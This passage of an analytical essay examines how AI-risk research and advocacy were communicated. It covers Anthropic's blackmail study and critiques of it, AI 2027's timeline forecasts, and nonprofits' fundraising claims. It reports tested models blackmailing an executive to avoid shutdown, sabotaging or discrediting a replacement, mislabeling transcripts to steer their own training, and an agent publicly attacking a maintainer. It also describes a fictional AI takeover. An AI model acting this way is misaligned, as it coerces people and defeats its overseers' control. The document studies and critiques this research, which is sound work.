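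Aengus Lynch, a co-author, posted a thread that was more open about the search and explained the method better than the company's announcement did. "After iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude," Lynch wrote, it was a shock to see the same prompts work on "every other frontier model too". Lynch listed the added details and explained that each helped steer models toward seeing harm as their only option. But "every other frontier model" was too strong, since Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Johnson with the original prompt and did so in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

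Lynch also said that nobody had seen such blackmail in practice because companies gave their agents limited permissions and required human approval for many actions. The study cannot support the implication that only these restrictions held back an existing tendency, because its control runs had no such restrictions and produced no blackmail. A more modest explanation is that few real situations combine a threat, a deadline, a useful secret and no honest way out.

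In March 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The remark suggests that at least one person on the team saw the scenario as a story for people outside the field, few of whom would read as far as the caveats. But one anonymous comment cannot establish why the team ran the study, and wanting lawmakers to pay attention is compatible with careful research.

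### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, is repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Other researchers reported similar results, and by the late 1970s many expected to be able to talk with apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace did too, until he recorded and counted every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that one 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

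The first of the paper's four criticisms is that evidence for scheming is often anecdotal, and its main example is the TaskRabbit story. This criticism applies least to the blackmail study, since Anthropic reported rates over 100 runs and published its code. As far as the critics could tell, none of the main papers they reviewed had passed peer review.

They also argue that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition that could rule out a more mundane explanation. In one study of models that cheated at chess by altering the board, the researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly. The blackmail study had a control, but it removed the motive altogether, so it could not show how often a model would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office dispute with several decent ways to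 settle it.

A third complaint is that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and then treat its choice between them as sinister. Summerfield and colleagues point out that nobody would call a model a threat to humanity if it wavered between recommending two desserts after conflicting instructions. On this view, some "scheming" is just a model following a researcher's implied instructions. That doesn't fully explain the blackmail results, because Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%, when Anthropic told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

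The last criticism concerns Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Summerfield and colleagues reply that a language model can play many characters, as an actor can play a gangster, and that a performance on stage does not predict how the actor will behave at home. The comparison is a fair warning about words like "willing", but an agent playing a character can still do real damage if it has access to a real email account.

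The critics made a small error of their own. They wrote that Anthropic had admitted in supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways to reach the goal, but Anthropic had also explained this at length in the main text. They wrote that they did not mean to dismiss the possibility of scheming or even existential risk, and they wanted better methods because they took those risks seriously. They also answered the defense, also raised over biological weapons, that researchers are really worried about future models. That may be true in private, they wrote, but the researchers state in their papers' titles and abstracts that current models scheme.

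### Whether contrived tests are worth running

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist was much harsher, calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work" and objecting mainly that Anthropic had not described a realistic way for a model to receive emails like these and do harm by responding as it did. Real companies don't schedule the deletion of an AI agent for 5 p.m. and leave proof of an affair in its inbox, so a model may be treating such a setup as fiction and playing along.

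Evan Hubinger, who leads stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, replied that the company does not want Claude to blackmail people in unrealistic situations either. As thezvi summarizes the reply, the aim was to show that the behavior can occur at all. Another commenter argued that many sane people would do the same in the model's position. Hubinger agreed but thought they would do it to save themselves, a motive that is acceptable in humans but "very scary in AIs". Hubinger pointed to the version of the test without a goal conflict, where in this account the model blackmails solely to avoid being taken offline. In its report, Anthropic was less definite, writing that the cause could be a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the setup, and was probably a mixture.

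Nostalgebraist then rewrote the test as three scenarios in which the staff behaved more professionally and planned to replace Claude Opus 4 with an OpenAI model in one product feature, as a real company might. The model blackmailed the executive in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half of them. In others, it told colleagues about the affair or invented technical problems with its replacement. Nostalgebraist found this "much more alarming" than Anthropic's results because the situation was believable.

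The result depended on one sentence in the system prompt, which Anthropic had written and nostalgebraist had kept. It told the model to consider what its situation implied "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". When nostalgebraist deleted that part from one of the rewritten scenarios, the model showed no sign of self-preservation in any of ten runs. Both Lynch and nostalgebraist found that the blackmail persisted without it in Anthropic's original scenario. The original probably put enough other pressure on the model to produce blackmail anyway, while the milder scenarios did not. These were small, informal tests of a single model, but they came closer than the original study to measuring what might happen in an ordinary workplace.

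Some defenders of contrived tests argue that models also face strange situations in real use. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that developers' prompting habits, design choices and software bugs regularly put models in situations as strange as any test. Thezvi expects companies to keep giving agents more access and stronger goals, because such agents are too useful to forgo. If millions of agents are at work, even a rare combination of circumstances will sometimes occur.

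That is a good reason to look for failures before they happen, and the study showed that the safety training of 2025 did not reliably prevent this one. One well-documented case is enough to show that the behavior is possible. But the 96% is not a forecast, because researchers tuned the scenario to produce the behavior, so the rate doesn't help estimate how often it will happen elsewhere.

### What Anthropic found a year later

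*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reported Anthropic's investigation of the cause. The company considered whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concluded that the main problem was safety training for Claude 4 that consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with no examples of the model acting as an agent with tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a vast body of text. In their view, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might.

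Several experiments support this. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

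Just showing the model good behavior worked less well. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced the average misconduct rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas did at least as well.

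These findings undercut part of the first reading. In 2025 Anthropic had insisted that the blackmail came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion or error. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, much of that reasoning was the model continuing a familiar kind of story, which is close to what nostalgebraist had suspected. Anthropic had also taken similar results in other developers' models as a sign of a more fundamental risk. Training on the same science fiction would explain the similarity at least as well, but the 2026 experiments covered only Claude models and cannot settle the question. The success of a remedy also doesn't prove what caused the problem.

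An agent that sends a threatening email because its inbox resembles a thriller can still cause harm. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues wrote that this did not guarantee safety in other situations and that their methods could not rule out catastrophic actions.

Press coverage of the good results was less careful. The Jerusalem Post, citing Anthropic, reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward had stopped blackmailing in tests and scored perfectly. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, which makes a perfect score less impressive. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed this and warned that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

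*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described new failures in simulations, including agents that secretly altered work they objected to or helped a user conceal fraud. This time the caveats came early, with the opening summary stating that these were not real-world incidents. The researchers called their frequencies a rough ballpark, based on 20 runs per model in scenarios they had deliberately searched for. They also warned that a low rate might mean only that they had not found the setup that would make that model fail.

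One of their experiments had the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. A model had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed only what they told the model about how its labels would affect future training. Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled 85.6% of the transcripts when told that correct labels would discourage such refusals, but 16.7% when told that correct labels would encourage them. That difference is hard to dismiss as the model playing along with a story, although the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

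By then, AI agents were no longer coercing people only in tests set in invented companies. According to Lynch and colleagues, after a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and its relevance depends partly on what the agent's owner had told it to do.

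### Where the caveats dropped out

OpenAI's own summary of the TaskRabbit test in the system card left out the most important qualification, which was that the researcher had proposed TaskRabbit and done the browsing. A reporter who quoted the summary faithfully would still have misled readers. Later writers could have looked for those facts, but only OpenAI and ARC had them from the start.

The full report on the blackmail study included the facts, and most of the omissions and distortions came in the shorter versions. The opening chart left out the models that seldom blackmailed anyone, and the announcement left out the tuning. Lynch's thread mentioned the tuning but exaggerated how widely the prompts had worked. There was therefore a modest gap between Anthropic's public messaging and its technical assessment, but Anthropic never claimed that Claude was blackmailing actual people.

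Readers who passed the story on widened the gap. In *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, Belshaw quoted the Claude 4 system card and told readers that he had skipped over the detail to share the parts he considered most important. That detail included the conditions under which the blackmail occurred. A short account can include such conditions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that researchers deliberately introduce threats of shutdown and competing instructions, and adds, "These are stress tests, not ordinary interactions."

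## AI 2027: a scenario's date and its authors' forecasts

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a scenario in which AI overtakes humans at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. The two authors whose own forecasts are on record both thought it would probably take longer.

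### The story and its supporting studies

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they speed up its algorithm research by 50%. In early 2027 China steals one of its models, and AI begins to do all of the company's coding. AI then takes over the research too, with each model helping to build a better one, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has AI far more capable than the best humans. When staff find signs that the AI is working against them, the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

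The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. It also published supporting studies on computing power, timing, the speed of improvement, AI's possible goals, and security. The timing study, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster and one of the scenario's authors, gave a median of 2030. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the study but not the scenario, gave 2028, and three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. The FutureSearch forecasters explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an AI could do well on realistic coding tests and still be very far from doing the whole job.

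### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a forecast is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster assigns these chances to the arrival of some invention:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
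| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 27% in total | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which is the median. The forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance that the invention won't arrive then. The mode and median differ like this when the probability peaks early and then declines over decades.

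A scenario is less likely than the date it assumes, because its other details also have to come true. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would have the particular goals it has in the story. If the AI had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and, independently, a 15% chance of having those goals, the chance of both would be 3%.

Lifland also explained why the team didn't write down the most likely event at each step. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month. But the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%, so a scenario without any would be too calm.

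### What the authors believed and where they disclosed it

When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031. The AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives these dates, but it covers only two of the five authors. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as the most likely year or close to it, and that moving the story back a year or two would have been a lot of work.

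Kokotajlo and colleagues disclosed the difference in the website's first footnote. They wrote that their median was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". Lifland's median was four years later than the scenario's date.

Other parts of the publication undercut the footnote. The introduction to the PDF edition omits it. On its research page, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI 2027 "predicts AIs with superhuman coding ability in 2027", and only then called that date plausible. In a box in the online version, the project describes AI's rise past all humans over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The phrase seems to refer to the speed of the rise, since the same sentence allows that it could be five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily take it to mean the date. On November 22, 2025, more than seven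 months after publication, the project added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were later.

### How the date spread

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), an example of careful early coverage, called the scenario essentially a piece of rigorously researched science fiction. In the same column, Lifland described it more loosely, saying, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." Lifland thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2030.

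The scenario soon reached people who were unlikely to read its footnotes. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and a YouTube video about the scenario got millions of views. Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

The worst distortions came in January 2026, after the project published a new model with later dates. *The Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine *Inc.* ran a headline stating that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Even in the scenario, humanity dies in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

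The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident of 2027. It complained that reporters had compared its old mode with its new median, which made the change look bigger, and had mistaken Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. It accepted part of the blame for the first mistake, saying "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently".

### The critique of the timeline model

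The most detailed criticism came from a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simpler of the project's two timing models started from METR's measurements of "time horizons". An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The project put the 80% time horizon of the best AI of early 2025 at 15 minutes and estimated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

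The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. The total never exceeds 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), however many doublings are added, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. This is a problem for the year in the title, which was a mode, because the mode barely depended on how good AI already was.

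The 10% figure had a large effect on the results, but the first version of the model treated it as exactly known. The past data also didn't support this curve over others. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's measurements, and both fit about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

The write-up of the project's preferred model described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had "informed" those dates and agreed to clarify the text. titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood after finding the chosen dates in one of the write-up's tables, but still thought readers would get the wrong idea.

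The project had also published a graph of rising time horizons that did not come from either model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten the scenario for readability, called the graph "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo compared new AI models with it on social media. Lifland told titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After checking it against simulation runs, he agreed that the graph wasn't representative.

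Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, promised to fix most of the mistakes and paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility", because a revised model with medians of 2029 and 2030 still gave a 25 to 40% chance of them by the end of 2027. Lifland apologized for putting the revised model on the website without announcing it. The two first wrote that their overall median would not move significantly in response to the criticisms, but later edited the reply to say that it might. Another reader, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

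Lifland has since become more confident that the curve bends upward and now puts the probability at about 90%. He told AXRP that AI should eventually beat humans at tasks of any length, which implies an infinite horizon that steady exponential growth would never reach. This is a reason to expect the bend eventually, but not by any particular date. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two big limitations. In December 2025, the project added a disclaimer to its *Timelines Forecast* that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

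The flaws don't show that the team misreported its beliefs. The original models had given medians of 2027 and 2028, and Lifland had put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the models were missing something. But readers who saw the graphs and simulations could reasonably have thought the date came from the data.

### Revisions in both directions

The medians for AGI moved later through 2025:

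| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland attributed his move to 2033 partly to corrections to the model. The modes of the forecasts moved less. In the AXRP interview, recorded some months before its August 2026 release, he said that he and Kokotajlo still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely time, and that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

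In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the timelines slightly more. By then the project had added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same answer. However, the forecasters chose the inputs by judgment and acknowledged that they might have leaned toward their existing views, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

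The project's answer on the dates is sound. The January headlines in effect accused Kokotajlo of changing his forecast after a prediction failed, but nothing had failed, since 2027 had not begun, and he had announced the 2028 median before the scenario came out.

But the project changed what it was forecasting. An automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder it used in 2025, so comparing their dates understates how far the forecasts slipped. In mid-2026 the project also specified that its dates assumed AI would advance as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown, and admitted that it had been unclear about this before. The condition is reasonable, but it makes it harder to count a late arrival against the forecast.

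### The scenario and events by December 2026

The scenario's most dramatic events are still ahead, including the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027. Its account of 2026 got the main direction right. The section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and by December AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. The scenario's Agent-1 is a good hacker, as Claude Mythos Preview proved to be in April.

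The scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI companies' research into one national effort, was mostly wrong. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of such a merger. The scenario's six-month gap between American and Chinese models was more accurate, since the actual gap was about four months by one index. The forecasters did not think that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the story. They called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

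Overall, they estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They graded their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include. It also averages in the measure that matters most to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, which was much further behind than the others. That is partly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the story's starting point.

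Nobody knows the present speedup well. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled the speed of coding. A METR study found an improvement of 4 to 20%, which METR thought was too low, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

### Whether the title overstated the forecast

The title is accurate as a label for a story whose main events happen in 2027. But Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", so people had good reason to read the year as the date the team expected. *Comments on AI 2027* called the choice "very odd" because, by the forecasters' own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". If the events don't happen in 2027, some people may dismiss warnings in the later years that Kokotajlo and Lifland considered more dangerous.

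Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" had made people focus on the exact date more than the team expected. He still thought many had moved in the right direction, toward believing AGI could come soon. He may be right, but people could still have taken the wrong date from the title.

The project disclosed its choice of title, but it made the disclosure easy to miss, and readers missed it. This is a modest gap between its public messaging and its technical assessment, because the messaging left out a probability. The graph was a clearer gap, because its makers presented a curve as the forecast when no version of the model had produced it. Kokotajlo had changed his median two months before publication, so the project could have put November's note in the introduction from the start.

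## What advocacy nonprofits tell donors and the public

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* and its authors' forecasts, so readers could check the title against those forecasts. Campaign groups seldom publish forecasts of the harm they warn about, so their appeals are harder to check.

### Four appeals

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years and built it around a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares (MIRI, 2025). ControlAI, founded in October 2023, campaigns for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Its appeal to large donors is *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) makes a shorter case on its donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*. AIGSI and AISGF, two linked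 nonprofits that pay no salaries, make their case in *Preventing AI from killing everyone*.

| Group | Claim about extinction | Support offered | Probability given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | If anyone builds ASI with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" | The argument of the book | None |
| ControlAI | ASI could wipe out humanity, so countries must ban it | Warnings from AI scientists and company chiefs | None |
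| CAIS | Experts have compared the risk to pandemics or nuclear war | The experts' opinion | None |
| AIGSI × AISGF | AI "might literally kill everyone" | Figures on how well its chatbot and advertisements persuade | None |

A donor who reads "might" cannot tell whether the group means 1% or 60%. This is vagueness more than a gap between the group's public messaging and its own assessment, since a group can only leave out an estimate it has made.

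The experts CAIS cites signed its own 2023 statement, which listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority but did not call the risks equally large. The word "compared" is broad enough to describe this, but a donor could easily read it as a judgment about the size of the risks.

AIGSI × AISGF also call their work "literally the most effective way to spend money right now". They report that about 5% of people who see their long Reddit advertisements click on them, against a benchmark of 0.2 to 0.6%. They call this more than ten times better, though the actual ratio ranges from about 8 to 25 depending on which end of the benchmark is used. Users who rated the chatbot moved, on average, nearly halfway toward "Completely changed my mind". These figures include no comparison with other uses of the money, and a persuasive but false message could produce equally high ones.

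### MIRI's near-certainty

MIRI makes the most extreme claim of the four, and its candor is the hardest to fault. Right after the quoted sentence, it told donors that it was not exaggerating "for effect". It also kept the sentence's two conditions, that the builders have something like today's techniques and understanding of AI. Campos and Schiff describe the same views in MIRI's research: that giving advanced AI human values is an extremely difficult technical problem, and that AI's abilities will increase sharply at some point.

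In an online discussion of MIRI's communications plans, a sympathetic critic urged the institute to report the whole range of expert opinion, arguing that near-certainty sounds crazy and would hurt everyone who warns about AI. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, answered that it would be dishonest for MIRI to profess doubts its leaders don't have. The employee added that the claim doesn't require the safety problem to be hard, only that companies will build ASI before solving it, and conceded that the claim would be false if AI turned out safe by default. Another participant argued that even an AI with alien goals that had seized control might keep people alive, since doing so would take so few resources, and gave a 25 to 50% chance that "we all die" would fairly describe such a takeover.

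These disagreements are about whether MIRI is right. MIRI tells donors what its leaders think, though their views may well be badly calibrated, given how little anyone can know about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

In the fundraiser, MIRI describes its history too favorably. It wrote that from 2000 to about 2022 it mainly researched how to build such AI without catastrophe, but it actually spent its first five years trying to speed AI up. There will also be less technical work to check MIRI's message against in future, because its median budget for 2026 allotted $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research, much of it on governance.

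### ControlAI's odds

ControlAI estimated that it would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on ASI with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. It said in a footnote that it produced these numbers "mostly by gut feeling" after considering six barriers. For example, the issue would have to become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries. That would then have to lead to a ban that either includes the US and China or has enough power behind it to deter anyone who stays out.

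If the six steps were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 68% chance of success for the overall chance to reach 10%, and about 82% for it to reach 30%. The steps aren't independent, because success at one would help with the next, but the calculation shows how much has to go well. One commenter thought ControlAI was "enormously overestimating" its chances and asked for its forecasting record. Still, ControlAI called the 10% a long shot in the main text and disclosed where it came from. Its intended readers, people who might give $100,000 or more, also had reason to read the footnotes.

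The clearest gap in ControlAI's appeal is between its main text and a footnote on expert consensus. In the main text, ControlAI wrote that experts can form a consensus on only one way to avoid extinction, which is not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), and that politicians don't know this. In the footnote, it concedes that some experts think ASI can be built safely, and that the point most experts agree on is that ASI won't kill anyone if nobody builds it. Almost anyone would accept that point, but a lawmaker who heard only the main sentence could conclude that experts agree on a ban.

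ControlAI sees silence about the risk as the bigger problem. It argues that many researchers at AI companies fear extinction but won't say so in public, and that most of the lawmakers it has met had never had the risk explained to them. Its evidence about the researchers includes remarks heard at house parties in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### The deepfake campaign

ControlAI now considers it a failure if its staff spend time promoting concerns other than extinction. It was less strict before mid-2024, and one of its first three campaigns was against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). The campaign warned that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake from a single photo or ten seconds of speech.

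A critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, later called the campaign misleading. The critic said it used cherry-picked statistics to exaggerate the problem of deepfakes, and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. A defender who had worked on the campaign replied that the full arguments were in a separate policy report, and asked the critic, who had not named any passages, which ones exaggerated. ControlAI maintains in its 2026 appeal that the campaign was "a sincere effort".

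The charges about exaggeration and motive are therefore both unproven. But according to an earlier account that the defender also quoted, ControlAI began by running short campaigns on various subjects, partly to get its funding started. That is a rare direct statement that money affected what an AI safety group campaigned on, though it concerns the choice of subject, not the strength of the claims.

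### A "superhuman" forecaster

CAIS's most disputed claim made AI look more capable than the evidence allowed. In September 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine that searched for news articles, fed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returned a probability for any question. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the bot was right 87.7% of the time, give or take 1.4 points, which tied it with the human crowd at 87.0%. The researchers called the bot "superhuman" because they reasoned that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman themselves. They acknowledged further down that it did poorly on very recent events and that they didn't mean superhuman in every respect. A social media thread announcing the result got more than half a million views within two days.

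Critics objected within days, including in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, that the bot probably had access to information from after the forecast date, a problem known as data leakage. The bot was tested on events that had already happened, with its search restricted to older articles. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains why such restrictions fail. Websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines use newer data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

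CAIS's researchers had filtered out articles that obviously revealed later events. Paleka and colleagues point out that any such filter will miss some. A filter can also discard an updated article whose original version would have misled a forecaster at the time, which makes the bot look better than it is.

FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* added that the result had not held up on another set of questions, and that the bot beat the crowd only after its makers adjusted its answers. FutureSearch builds competing forecasting systems and disclosed the conflict of interest. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the figures as Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The crowd scored 0.0952. The bot scored 0.0999 before its makers statistically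 rescaled its probabilities and 0.0934 afterward.

A physicist who tried the public version of the bot got a forecast of a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube within about two weeks, while Metaculus put the chance at 2%. The bot also gave a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone would run 100 meters in a tenth of a second by 2030.

Live tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best bots together scored 11.3 points worse than Metaculus's professional forecasters in the third quarter of 2024, when CAIS made its announcement. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.26 points and no longer statistically significant. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion, although Good Judgment, which sells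 human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison date from July 2024. CAIS was probably about two years early, but its claim was still closer than the forecaster Nate Silver's guess of 15 or 20 years, which the announcement was meant to rebut.

The public claim was exaggerated, but it matched the research report, which was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. SecureBio's paper on Llama 2 also contained exaggeration.

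### Rules that covered models already released

In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed a category for general-purpose models trained with 10^23 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. It said these models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers would have had to submit to outside audits and promise to pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But by Epoch AI's estimate, Meta had used more than 10^23 operations to train the largest Llama 2 model, which it had released that summer and could no longer withdraw.

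The Future Society was proposing a precaution rather than predicting a disaster, but its lower limit was a mistake because it applied the word "existential" to models that people were using without catastrophe.

StopAI, a protest group, reportedly went further, claiming that every model above 10^23 operations risked a sudden takeoff ending in extinction and demanding that these models be deleted. It reportedly later removed the passage from its website. The writer who repeated this allegation could not verify it.

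### The search for failed predictions

That writer, a supporter of AI safety, was investigating whether the movement had "cried wolf". Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount its predictions because AI systems "keep not ending the world". The writer examined five such accusations and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. The open letter calling for a pause, the CAIS statement and a 2023 article by Yudkowsky in *Time* gave no dates. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that wrong before 2043.

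The writer then asked on Twitter for examples. The replies included the claims about The Future Society and StopAI, as well as complaints about GPT-2, but the writer counted none of the replies as a specific, falsified prediction of catastrophe.

This is weak evidence that none exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's views. The standard was also too high to catch anyone who stays vague. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster, and the writer admitted that people have every right to be suspicious of a predicted doom that can be postponed forever. The search also would not have caught false statements about the present, such as Tristan Harris's about Llama 2 and anthrax. The writer did say that if AI able to disempower humanity hasn't appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf.

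In the comments, a researcher complained about a popular anonymous account that posts memes about AI risk. The account had announced that Anthropic had caught Claude trying to steal its own weights, without mentioning that researchers had set up the situation. Another commenter defended the post, saying that every short summary cuts context, but this one left out the condition that produced the behavior.

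### Which messages move people

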